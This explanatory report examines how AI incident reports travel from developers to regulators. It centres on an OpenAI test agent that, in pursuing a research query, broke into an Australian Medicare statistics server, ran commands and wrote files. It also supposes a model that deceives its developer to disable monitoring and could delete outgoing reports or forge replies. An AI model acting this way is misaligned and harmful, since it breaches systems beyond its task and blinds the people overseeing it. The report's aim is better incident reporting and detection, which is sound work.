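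In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI set an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one federal health body, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about Australia's national health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. It found a way to run commands on the site's server, read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

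Press accounts give conflicting dates, mostly because of time zones. The agent got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, probably by mistake, since the other accounts agree on June. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August, while the tabled documents show that the company's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, still the morning of 9 September in San Francisco. The widely quoted delay of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, but the actual delay was just under 83 days.

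| Stage (Australian eastern time) | Start | End | Time taken | Who held the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | 19 June | By 12 August | About 54 days | Nobody had noticed |
| Discovery to email | 12 August | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | About 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35½ hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 11 September | 15 September | About 4 days | Services Australia |
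| Signals Directorate to the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 15 September | About 19 September | About 4 days | Government agencies |

The news took about 38 days to reach the prime minister's office after OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI accounts for 29 of those days and the government for nine. The 54 days before OpenAI learned of it were mainly a failure of the company's monitoring, although Australian agencies did not notice the intrusion either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

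Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report incidents, so no fixed AI reporting deadline applied to any of these steps, and the delays did not breach an AI reporting rule. The case is evidence of how long these steps took. In October the government was still considering a reporting law. It plans to pass national AI laws early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* in Sydney.

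If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have been 26 days late. If OpenAI had instead emailed the same inbox on the day it found the breach, and Services Australia had worked at the same pace, the Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, would still have heard only after about five days, and the prime minister's office after nine. Removing OpenAI's delay would have saved more time than fixing any other step, but the news would still not have reached the Directorate within 72 hours.

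### Inside the developer

OpenAI attributed its 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to the affected organisations. Companies have reason to be careful, since a wrong accusation or garbled description wastes the victim's time.

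But the wait did not produce an accurate account. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its 28 September statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces in large part, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A notice on 13 August might have contained the same mistake or worse ones, but it would have let Services Australia start looking for the flaw four weeks earlier. The flaw was still there when the agency's staff confirmed it on 15 September, and anyone else could have found it in the meantime.

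OpenAI also missed a chance to tell the government in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, about 20 days after the discovery, according to the Romanian news site HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which cites The Guardian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) notes that Marles later said Altman did not mention the breach. Either the security team's report had not reached Altman, or he knew about the breach and did not pass it on. In both cases, the company's map needed a row for executives who meet officials, so that they would get a list of unreported incidents before each meeting.

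The map should also record who wrote and approved each notice. Kwon told the hearing that he did not think staff had used AI to draft the email, but said he would check. The Guardian later reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, and that people had reviewed and sent the final version. Drafting with AI need not cause a delay or an error, but four weeks after the email, the executive answering for it could not say how his company had produced it.

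A reporting chain that can handle one urgent report may back up when a large review of past activity produces dozens. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A developer should estimate how many notices its lawyers and security staff can send in a day. It should also decide the order in which to send them, starting with victims whose systems are still exposed.

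OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon apologised again at the hearing on 6 October and said the company now accepted that it should tell those affected even when it has only some of the facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now undertakes to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. Kwon also promised to use the right channels, so that several parts of a government hear of an incident. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, the company will set up a task force with independent Australian experts to focus on notification and coordination.

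Other changes address the 54 days. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and says the current system would have detected the agent's activity and paged a team for urgent review. It also blocked live internet access in these research environments, so agents work from stored copies of web pages. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models with tools until it has further safeguards.

These promises would be easier to check if they set a specific time limit. "Immediately" is too vague for the "time allowed" column of a map, and so is the promise from Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, who told the same inquiry that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Both companies said they would welcome a mandatory reporting rule.

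### Outside firms

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, but a developer can't count on its own records when another company runs the test. Some of the 2026 incidents involving Google's and Anthropic's models happened at outside firms that were testing the models for the two companies. A test firm may be best placed to answer the main questions about those break-ins. To judge Gemini's use of guessed credentials, an investigator would need to know exactly what scope the testers had set. To trace how Anthropic's models reached the internet, the investigator would need the network settings and a list of every outside address the models contacted.

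A contractor that runs the test environment holds those records, but the American state laws place the duty to report on the developer. The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the laws don't settle whether a contractor's knowledge counts. Suppose a test firm notices at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027 that a model has used deception to disable its monitoring, and first tells the developer in its regular report at 9 a.m. on Friday. If a court treated the firm's knowledge as the developer's, New York's 72 hours would have run out on Thursday morning, a day before anyone at the developer had heard of the incident. The developer could argue that it discovered nothing until Friday, but it is much easier to avoid the argument through the contract.

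The contract should name a phone number that the test firm must call, day or night, within a few hours of noticing that a model has left its environment or interfered with its controls. Testers should not have to decide before calling whether the event meets a legal definition. They should preserve the logs and hand over a copy, and the confidentiality clause should let both sides share those records with regulators. The parties also need to agree who will warn anyone whose systems the model has entered, since otherwise each may assume the other has done it. These duties should outlast the contract because a review can uncover an incident months after the work ends.

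Cloud hosts, which rent out the computers that models run on, can also hear of an incident early. If an agent attacks someone from a rented server, the victim sees the host's network address in its logs and may complain to the host's abuse desk. The desk's staff may treat this as an ordinary hacking complaint and forward it to a billing contact at the developer. The developer can ask the host to send such complaints to the developer's security team, then send a test message to that team's address.

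Companies that deploy a developer's model in their own products receive users' complaints, and the European Commission's draft guidance would give some of them only 24 hours to pass on a serious incident. A start-up that has built a product on another company's model may be able to reach that company only through a general support form. The model developer should give such customers a reporting address and time how long a message sent there takes to reach the safety lead.

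Under Article 54 of the AI Act, developers from outside the European Union must generally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The AI Office can send questions to the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer. The tasks the article gives the representative cover documents and cooperation with the authorities, but not sending incident reports, so the developer should decide whether its own staff or the representative will file them. It should also check that the representative can reach someone at headquarters on a Sunday, because the AI Office may send an urgent question to the representative first.

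### Inside government

Once a developer sends a report, it no longer controls what happens to it, and the report may still have to go through several hand-offs before it reaches someone who can act. At Services Australia, the first hand-off was to the intake desk, the staff who receive and sort incoming messages. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for the public to report security weaknesses. Staff checked the inbox in a "daily sweep", yet the email waited 35½ hours.

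Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, and added that it tends to receive hoaxes. An unexpected message claiming that an AI agent has broken into a government server could easily look like a hoax. But the agency had a round-the-clock Cyber Security Operations Centre, whose analysts took up the case on the night of 14 September. If messages to the public inbox had gone straight to that centre, someone could have read OpenAI's message early on Thursday morning.

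Checking the notification caused the next delay. The cybersecurity team began sorting it on Friday afternoon, started initial validation on Monday, and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September with the help of penetration testers, specialists who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The team told the Signals Directorate the same day. OpenAI's wording may have encouraged the team to work in this order. The company described a "security vulnerability" in an inbox for vulnerability reports, and staff first set out to establish whether the vulnerability existed. They might have acted differently if OpenAI had written in the subject line that its AI agent had entered their server in June.

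Services Australia thus made a smaller version of OpenAI's mistake by holding the information until it had verified it. It could have told the Signals Directorate on Friday that it had an unconfirmed report. It could also have asked OpenAI, whose email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived. Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day, and Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done. Calling OpenAI on the first afternoon, on a number found independently of the email, would have dealt with the risk of a hoax.

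Beyond the Signals Directorate, the report had to reach other agencies and ministers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* states that Gallagher was notified in the week of 14 September and the prime minister's office on the weekend that followed. The tabled documents agree, and show that the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, its coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute were notified nine days after the email. The institute, the government's specialist body on AI risk, therefore learned of the country's first known breach by an AI agent about four days after the Signals Directorate did. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, after a call with Altman.

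Ministers' offices and technical staff need information for different reasons. In the texts and emails, government staffers worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. A regulator's map should therefore include the minister's office and set a time for telling it, but the technical response should not wait for the office's approval.

The Australian government has mostly responded with reviews. It also closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. A taskforce led by the prime minister's department is examining whether existing processes suit AI-related cyber incidents, and its findings will inform the planned legislation. The Signals Directorate is helping with a separate forensic investigation, and the government is taking advice on whether anyone committed an offence.

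Before an incident, developers can ask the agency the questions in the map: who reads the inbox, during which hours, and who they pass reports to. A company that has had no reply from a named person within a day should telephone the agency and keep contacting more senior staff until someone confirms that they have the report.

### One front door or several

The Medicare case raises a choice between two designs. In a single-door system, the developer reports to one body, which forwards the report to every other authority that needs it. In a parallel system, the developer sends the report to each authority directly.

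Reporting to a single office is easier for the developer. During an incident, the people who understand it best are also trying to stop it, and each extra recipient means another address to keep current, another form and another official asking for a call. A single office can also see patterns that separate agencies would miss. OpenAI's review found activity at four Australian bodies, two federal and two state, and each could see only what had happened on its own website. A central office with all four reports would have known at once that one company's agents had been probing government data across the country.

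The weakness of a single front desk is that every authority depends on it. Services Australia took on that role by accident because OpenAI wrote to it, and the other authorities waited while it read and checked the email. The sender also can't tell from the front desk's acknowledgement whether other authorities have the report, unless it lists which ones have received a copy and when.

Parallel reporting removes that dependence. If OpenAI had telephoned the Signals Directorate when it emailed Services Australia, a delay in reading the email would not have held up the national cyber agency. But parallel reporting makes more work for the developer and adds some security risk. Staff may correct one copy of a report and forget another, and several agencies may each assume that another is in charge. Every additional recipient also learns of a weakness that the victim may not yet have fixed.

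A developer can get most of the benefit of both by separating the first notice from what follows. The first notice is one page, identical for every recipient, and lists all of them at the top so that each official knows whom to call. It leaves out details that would let a reader repeat the attack, and the developer sends those only to the victim and the technical agency. The recipients then choose one of themselves to collect and distribute updates. This works only if someone in government accepts the role, so the developer should propose a lead agency in the first notice and ask for confirmation.

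The law already pushes developers to report to several authorities in parallel. The theft of model weights described earlier would require full reports to five authorities, and no state has committed to forwarding a report to the others. A developer's map therefore needs a separate last row for each authority, with its own channel, deadline and proof of receipt.

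## Choosing a fallback for when the direct line is down

The direct line to an authority may fail during an incident because the portal is down or the official who used to answer has changed jobs. A developer has to choose a fallback in advance and decide how long staff should wait before using it. Staff also need a way to detect the failure, because they often can't tell whether a message has reached someone who will read it.

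### How a direct line fails

| Failure | What the sender sees | How long it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's portal is down | An error page or a form that hangs | Minutes, unless the portal accepts the form and then loses it |
| Nobody is at the desk | Voicemail, an answering service or silence | Until the next shift, which is 64 hours from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday |
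| The address is out of date | An error message if the mailbox no longer exists, otherwise nothing | Until someone looks in the old mailbox |
| The contact has left | An automatic reply, an error message or nothing | Months, if nobody writes to the contact between incidents |
| The receiver takes the message for spam or a hoax | Nothing | Until someone checks the junk folder or the sender calls |
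| The incident has disabled the company's network | Staff cannot log in or send anything | Minutes |
| An intruder or a misbehaving agent controls the company's network | Everything looks normal | Until someone checks by another channel |

An error page that appears early does little harm, because the sender knows at once to try something else. A channel that fails silently is more dangerous. A dead telephone number or an abandoned inbox is a *hidden failure*, a fault in a rarely used channel that nobody notices until someone uses or tests the channel.

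The last row matters more for AI developers than for most companies. In the New York example, a model deceived its developer to disable monitoring. If such a model also had access to staff email, it could delete an outgoing report or forge a reply from the regulator. Staff who suspect this should write the report on a device that has never been connected to the affected network and confirm receipt by telephone.

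### Three Mile Island and the answering service

A well-known case of an unstaffed desk comes from nuclear power. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. It took the operators hours to understand what was happening. They declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m., according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from the President's Commission that investigated the accident.

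The plant then had to tell the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose regional office was near Philadelphia. According to *Task No. 5 Chronology and Status* (Bernero, 1979), a draft timeline from the NRC's inquiry, the plant tried to reach that office from 7:10 to 7:45 a.m. An answering service took the first call and tried to find the duty officer and the region's deputy director, who were both on their way to work. According to the President's Commission, the service telephoned their homes, while Bernero mentions a beeper.

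The regional office got the message when its switchboard opened at 7:45. It called the control room five minutes later and kept the line open. By then the plant had raised the alert to a general emergency, the highest level.

The answering service therefore delayed the report by about 35 minutes. The operators had taken nearly three hours to recognise an emergency, so a perfect line to the regulator would have removed only a small part of the total delay. Pennsylvania's officials heard sooner, when the plant reached the state emergency agency at 7:02. Soon after 7:15, a state nuclear engineer on the telephone to the control room heard staff order an evacuation of one of the buildings. Because the plant contacted the state and the NRC separately, the problem at the NRC's office did not hold up the state's response.

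The NRC later installed dedicated lines to every plant, mainly because of problems other than the answering service. The NRC (1998) attributed its communication problems in the first days of the accident largely to overload at the local telephone company's switch. Bernero adds that different people kept coming to the phone at both ends, which made it hard for headquarters to follow events. The NRC warned AT&T at 10:10 a.m. that it might need special service (Bell System, 1979), but a three-way connection between the control room, the region and headquarters was not in place until 4:34 p.m.

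These two failures needed different remedies. A dedicated line avoids congestion, but nobody would have been in the office to answer it at 7:10 that morning, so the regulator also needed someone on duty at all hours.

The dedicated line became the Emergency Notification System, or ENS. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-97* (1986) describes it as an automatic ring-down service, meaning that the telephone at the NRC Operations Center rings as soon as a caller picks up the handset. Of the seven communication functions that the NRC listed in 1991 as essential in a reactor emergency, only the ENS did not run over the public telephone network.

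### Optus and the old mailbox

An address can go out of date within a week, as a telecoms case from Australia shows. Around midnight at the start of Thursday 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the phone company Optus stopped some customers from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. More than 600 calls failed over 13 hours, according to the BBC's *Telecoms company sent emails to wrong addresses during deadly outage*, and officials have linked the outage to three deaths. Optus had to notify the federal communications department, emergency services and the telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA).

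*Issue with calls to Triple Zero in SA and WA* (Optus, 2025) includes the company's emails to the department. At 2:45 p.m. on the Thursday, Optus' government affairs office wrote that some customers in two states were having trouble with emergency calls. At 2:52 it wrote that the problem was over and that ten calls may have been affected.

Both emails went to an address that the department no longer used for outage notices. Nobody there read them until after ACMA's chair telephoned a senior official about the outage at 3:30 p.m. on Friday, 24 hours and 45 minutes after the first email, according to the transcript of the Australian Senate's *Environment and Communications Legislation Committee* (2025). Staff then searched their mailboxes and found the emails. Optus had also copied them to an address in the minister's office, but the department didn't call that office about the outage until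 Friday afternoon.

Officials first told the senators that the old mailbox was redundant and that nobody checked it. Kathleen Silleri, whose team ran it, corrected them. The mailbox still received general alerts about weather and other hazards, and staff looked at it at least every two days, but they had no roster for checking it. Because the mailbox still worked, Optus's emails went through without an error message.

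The address had changed very recently. iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to inform gov of Triple Zero outage* reports that the department created the new one on 27 August, told phone companies on 11 September and heard from Optus on 12 September that it had updated its systems. Optus sent 272 other notices to the right place, but the most important ones went astray. When the department pointed out the mistake on 22 September, the government affairs office replied that it would add the address to "our database". This suggests that Optus had updated the system that sent routine notices but not the contact list of the people who wrote to the government by hand. If so, the arrival of all 272 routine notices did not show whether the route people used for urgent ones worked.

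The department's own checks did not prevent the error either. On 10 September, eight days before the outage, it had asked phone companies how they notify others of outages, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Progress Report* (2026). A company can answer such a request accurately while one of its staff still has the wrong address. A test message from each person who might send a notice would have been a better check.

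Even in the right inbox, the email could easily have waited until Friday. The department receives tens of outage notices a day, and this one reported ten affected calls instead of 600 and described a brief problem that Optus had already fixed. Officials said they act on every notice that mentions Triple Zero, but they had also told the senators that this one looked like many others.

On the same afternoon, Optus made a similar mistake with Telstra, the company that answers Triple Zero calls, but the two companies corrected it within about ten minutes. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Optus phoned Telstra's incident team at 3:17 p.m. to say an email was coming. The team replied that nothing had arrived, and Optus found it had mistyped the address and resent the email. This mistake was caught quickly because the phone call had told the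 team to expect the message.

Officials blamed Optus alone for the misdirected notice. "Notification occurs when it is given to the right recipient," the department's deputy secretary, James Chisholm, told the Australian Senate. Senators asked why the department had not set the old mailbox to forward messages, and officials could not say whether it had. Optus was responsible for using the right address, but forwarding takes almost no effort, and the department had more to lose than the sender if a notice went missing. The courts are unlikely to settle who was right soon, because the two breaches ACMA (2026) alleged when it sued Optus Mobile in July were about failing to carry the emergency calls.

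The Department of Infrastructure now logs notices and escalates them according to the scale of the incident, and it has given mobile operators written protocols for notifying it, according to its *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled a similar change more firmly. When its Operations Center's telephone numbers changed in 1994, it amended its regulations, set the switch for noon on 31 May and required plants to correct their procedures and "any other affected documentation" (NRC, 1994). A developer can apply the same standard when a regulator's address changes. Someone should correct it in the reporting software, on the printed contact sheet and in the phones of everyone who might write to the regulator, then send a test using each.

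### Keeping the fallback independent

A fallback is of little use if a single event, called a *shared cause*, disables both it and the direct line. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-77* (1985) describes one at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan. The plant had changed the power supply for its ENS telephone without a formal review. The new supply had no battery backup and, contrary to the emergency plan, was not independent of the plant's ordinary telephone service. On 8 January 1984, one emergency generator was out for maintenance when the other overheated and stopped, and the plant lost nearly all its alternating current. With that wiring, a single power failure could have cut off both the direct line and the fallback.

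Another example came up at the Australian hearing when a senator asked about government contracts with Optus. The department's chief operating officer listed one for the department's own telephone services, worth about A$1.7 million and running from 2024 to 2026. Nothing suggests that these phones failed in September 2025, but a wider Optus outage might stop the company from sending a notice and also stop the department from answering its phones.

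AI developers should check whether their fallback depends on the same systems as the direct line. A company's email, chat and paging may all rely on one login service, and staff may have to shut that service down to contain an AI agent. The fallback should therefore work with the company's network switched off. This requires phones from a different provider, a printed list of numbers, and a portal account that staff can open from an outside computer. The developer should also ask whether the regulator uses the developer's own model to sort incoming mail, because an incident with that model could affect both sending and receiving the report.

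### What outage rules require

Other industries have had to decide whether an outage extends a deadline, which substitute channels count as filing and what proves that a report arrived. The US nuclear rule, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72), is the clearest on timing and substitutes. An operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Operations Center over the Emergency Notification System (ENS) within an hour of declaring an emergency. For lesser events, the limits are one, four or eight hours. If the ENS is not working, the operator must use the ordinary telephone service, another dedicated telephone system or "any other method which will ensure that a report is made". An appendix lists the numbers to call, and the rule grants no extra time.

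The rule also requires operators to notify the NRC within eight hours of a major loss of communications, such as an ENS outage. In a 1980 bulletin, the NRC had asked them to call or relay a message within an hour of finding any ENS extension dead. Reporting this quickly shortens hidden failures, as long as someone checks the telephone often enough to find the fault.

EU law is less complete. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to send a first notice within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If a technical problem stops a firm from using the official template, Article 19 requires it to notify the authority by "alternative means" but doesn't list any. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must say so before the deadline passes and explain why, so it still needs a working channel.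 DORA is the only one of the four regimes here whose main text requires the authority to acknowledge each report.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital parts to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe security incidents through a single EU platform, with an early warning due within 24 hours. As adopted in 2024, the act does not provide a substitute for the platform or extra time if it is down, so one outage can stop every manufacturer from filing.

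Drug companies must report serious suspected side effects to EudraVigilance, the EU's side-effect database, within 15 days. Article 107 of the EU medicines directive makes no exception for outages and leaves system failures to the European Medicines Agency's technical guidance. The database sends back an automatic message showing whether each report passed its checks, so a company learns about defective reports as well as lost ones.

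| Regime | Does an outage extend the deadline? | Substitute that counts | Proof of receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, 10 CFR 50.72 | No | Other telephone lines, or any method that ensures a report | None specified, but the normal report is a live call |
| EU finance, DORA | No, though a firm can explain a delay before the deadline | "Alternative means" | The authority must acknowledge |
| EU product security, Cyber Resilience Act | No provision | None named | None specified |
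| EU medicines, EudraVigilance | No provision in Article 107 | Left to technical guidance | Automatic message for each report |
| AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU | No provision | None named | None specified |

Neither the AI laws nor the EU's Code of Practice has a rule for outages. The three state laws require companies to report to the office, and a separate clause requires the office to set up a mechanism for receiving reports. A company could therefore argue that calling or emailing the right official satisfies the law when the mechanism is down, but nobody has tested that argument. It is safest to assume that the deadline stays the same and that only the official channel is certain to count.

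A legislature could close the gap in a few lines, and could borrow parts of a US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) telecoms rule as it stood in 2015. The rule covered reports that another federal body passed to the FCC within 120 minutes of an outage. The FCC had a duty officer available 24 hours a day, and if telephone service failed in Washington, it could announce another place to send notices. An oral report counted, but a written one had to follow by the next business day.

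Proposals for AI incident reporting already borrow from nuclear power. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours, under a system modeled partly on the NRC's. A law that copies the nuclear deadlines should also copy the rule on how to report when the direct line is down.

Until then, a developer can ask each office in writing whether a call or an email counts while the portal is down, which number or address to use, and who will confirm. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-62* (1985) gave plants ordinary telephone numbers as a backup to the ENS without waiting for them to ask.

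### A procedure for switching

A company should decide in advance how long to wait for a reply before using the fallback, so that the compliance manager doesn't have to decide under pressure. If life is in danger, one person should telephone while another files, without waiting. For a 72-hour deadline, an hour is reasonable. Waiting longer gains little, because a staffed desk can answer a call or email within an hour and an unstaffed one may not answer until the next working day. For California's 15-day deadline, a company can allow one working day.

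1. File through the direct line. Save the confirmation or the error message with the time.
2. If there is an error, try once more after 15 minutes. If the form goes through, wait the set time for an acknowledgement from a named person.
3. If none comes, switch to the fallback. Telephone first, using a number that the company obtained and tested before the incident.
4. Ask the person who answers for a name and role, and have them read back the incident number and the main facts. Someone who can only take a message has not acknowledged the report.
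5. If no responsible person answers, move to the next contact on the list, and keep trying the direct line every hour.
6. Log every attempt as it happens, including the failures.
7. When the direct line works again, file the full report there under the same incident number, and state when and to whom the company first gave notice.

Suppose a New York developer discovers an incident at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 June 2027, so its report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The manager has the report ready on Saturday afternoon, and her log might look like this:

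| Time | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 15:00 | State portal | Error page, screenshot saved |
| 15:15 | State portal | Same error |
| 15:20 | Department's telephone number | Voicemail; left name, number and incident number |
| 15:25 | Email to two named officials | No reply after an hour |
| 16:25 | A state emergency desk staffed at all hours | Operator agrees to find the department's duty official |
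| 17:10 | Call from the duty official, whom the manager rings back through the emergency desk | Official reads back the incident number and main facts |
| Monday, 09:20 | State portal | Full report accepted, reference number saved |

The state has known about the incident since Saturday evening, and the Monday filing removes any doubt about whether the call counted. If the portal had stayed down past 6 p.m. on Monday, the log and the official's name would have been the company's best evidence that it had tried to comply. The manager also called the official back through a desk she already knew, which protects against someone posing as the regulator.

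The emergency desk is the weakest part of this plan. Its operator may know nothing about AI reports and have no list of officials to call. The developer should ask in advance whether the desk will pass such a message on, because an answering service that could not find anyone delayed the call from Three Mile Island.

### When a sender can be sure

The procedure ends with an acknowledgement, which still leaves some uncertainty. Computer scientists study this through the *two generals problem*. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy in a valley. They will win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing dawn but won't attack until he knows it arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. The second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so he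 wants a confirmation of that, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If any plan could, one of them would use the fewest messages. The sender of the last message in that plan cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Because the plan must never leave a general attacking alone, the receiver must also attack whether or not the message reaches him. The generals could then leave that message out and still have a working plan, which contradicts its being the shortest. A plan with no messages cannot work either, because the second general would not know the hour.

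Reporting an incident is an easier problem, because the company and the regulator do not need to act at the same moment. The company needs to know that a responsible official has the report, and one genuine acknowledgement is enough to confirm this. The official does not need to know whether the acknowledgement arrived, since they will act on the report anyway. If the company hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the report or the reply went missing, but in either case it should send the report again. At worst, the official receives a duplicate, which they can recognise by its incident number.

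A company that resends its report until someone acknowledges it will therefore never wrongly believe that the regulator has it, but the report may still miss the deadline. If a portal is down all weekend, every attempt to use it will fail, so the procedure switches to another channel after two attempts. The benefit of an extra channel depends on how often each channel fails and whether they fail together.

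The argument holds only if the company interprets the acknowledgement correctly. A confirmation page shows that a server stored the form, and a read receipt shows that a person or a program opened an email. An automatic reply can show that a file passed technical checks, as in EudraVigilance, but not that an official has understood it. At Three Mile Island, the person who answered the first call had no authority to act and could not reach anyone who did. The company should log which kind of confirmation it has and keep the report open until a responsible person replies.

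The two generals problem applies in full when both sides must act together. A developer and a government agency may want to announce a breach at the same hour, or the developer may need to publish a warning just as the victim closes the weakness. Since neither side can be certain that the last message arrived, they should agree beforehand on what happens if one goes missing. If early publication would help attackers, the developer should hold its announcement until the agency confirms. If people need the warning to protect themselves, the developer should publish at the agreed time unless the agency objects.

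### Speed and secrecy

Fallback channels are often less private than the direct line. A portal may encrypt a report and restrict who can open it, while an ordinary email may pass through several companies and sit in a shared inbox. If the report describes an unfixed weakness, anyone who reads it could exploit that weakness.

Waiting for a secure channel is also risky because the weakness stays open in the meantime, as it did while OpenAI's email sat in the Medicare inbox. How long to wait depends mostly on who already knows about the weakness. If an agent or intruder is still using it, secrecy protects little and the company should telephone at once. If the activity has stopped and nobody else seems to know, it may be worth taking a few hours to reach a secure channel, unless the legal deadline is close. A company can rarely be sure that nobody else knows, so the wait should be short and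 have a fixed end.

The one-page first notice described earlier avoids most of the conflict because it leaves out the method of attack. The developer can send it over an insecure fallback and describe the method later in an encrypted file or a conversation with a verified official. A voicemail should contain even less, because the caller does not know who will play it. If an affected server is still exposed, naming it would show a reader where to look, so the notice can name only the organisation and leave the rest for the call.

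The Cyber Resilience Act handles the same tension by separating filing from sharing. The manufacturer must still report within 24 hours, but in exceptional circumstances the national cybersecurity team that receives the report may delay passing it to other countries' teams while the weakness remains sensitive. The authority best placed to help therefore hears quickly, and fewer people learn the details. The three American state laws have no comparable rule for delaying when a report is shared within government, so a developer that wants limits on sharing should ask for them in the report.

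If the company and the regulator have not exchanged keys before an incident, an official working on a Saturday night may be unable to open an encrypted report. The two sides should exchange keys when they exchange telephone numbers, then send each other a harmless encrypted message to check that both can read it.

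## Calculating the chance that a report arrives in time

A report arrives in time only if every hand-off works and the delays add up to less than the deadline. A company can estimate both chances with simple arithmetic and use the result to choose between fixes, such as a second phone line or a time limit for its lawyer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes the same split when estimating whether a reactor crew will complete a task. In its method, Pc is the chance that the crew makes an error despite having enough time, and Pt is the chance that the task takes longer than the time available. The chance that the crew fails is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

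In the New York example, the company's report passes from an engineer to a safety lead, a lawyer, a compliance manager and finally a state official. It counts as arrived when a responsible official has it, which is probably a stricter test than the state laws apply. The failure rates and delays given for the company are illustrative, not measured.

### Every hand-off has to work

Suppose each of the four hand-offs works 98% of the time, so one message in 50 fails because somebody forgets it, misunderstands it or sends it to the wrong place. The whole chain then works 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 92% of the time. The company loses about one report in 13, although each hand-off looks reliable by itself.

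If failures are rare and independent, so that one does not make another more likely, adding their probabilities gives nearly the same answer, 4 × 2% = 8%. Lundteigen and Rausand use this shortcut in their reliability engineering lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, for automatic safety equipment such as a system that stops a storage tank from overflowing. The sensor, the control logic and the valve must all work, so the chance that the system fails is roughly the sum of their three failure probabilities.

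To lose only one report in 50, the company would need each of the four hand-offs to work 99.5% of the time. Removing hand-offs is usually easier. If the safety lead files a short notice herself and the lawyer reviews it afterwards, the report goes through two hand-offs instead of four and has a 96% chance of arriving in time.

### What a fallback adds

The last hand-off goes through the state's portal. Suppose the portal fails 5% of the time and, when it does, the manager uses a phone line that fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases.

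The portal and the phone may not fail independently, because a company that shuts down its network to contain an AI agent could lose both. Suppose the portal fails 5% of the time, and one in five of those failures has a shared cause that also takes out the phone. In the rest, the phone still fails 10% of the time. Both channels then fail in 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 1.4% of cases, nearly three times the 0.5% expected if they failed independently.

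| Arrangement | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Portal alone | 5% |
| Portal and phone, failures independent | 0.5% |
| Portal and phone, one portal failure in five also takes out the phone | 1.4% |
| The same, plus a second phone exposed to the same shared cause | 1.0% |
| The same, plus a second phone that the shared cause cannot reach | 0.14% |

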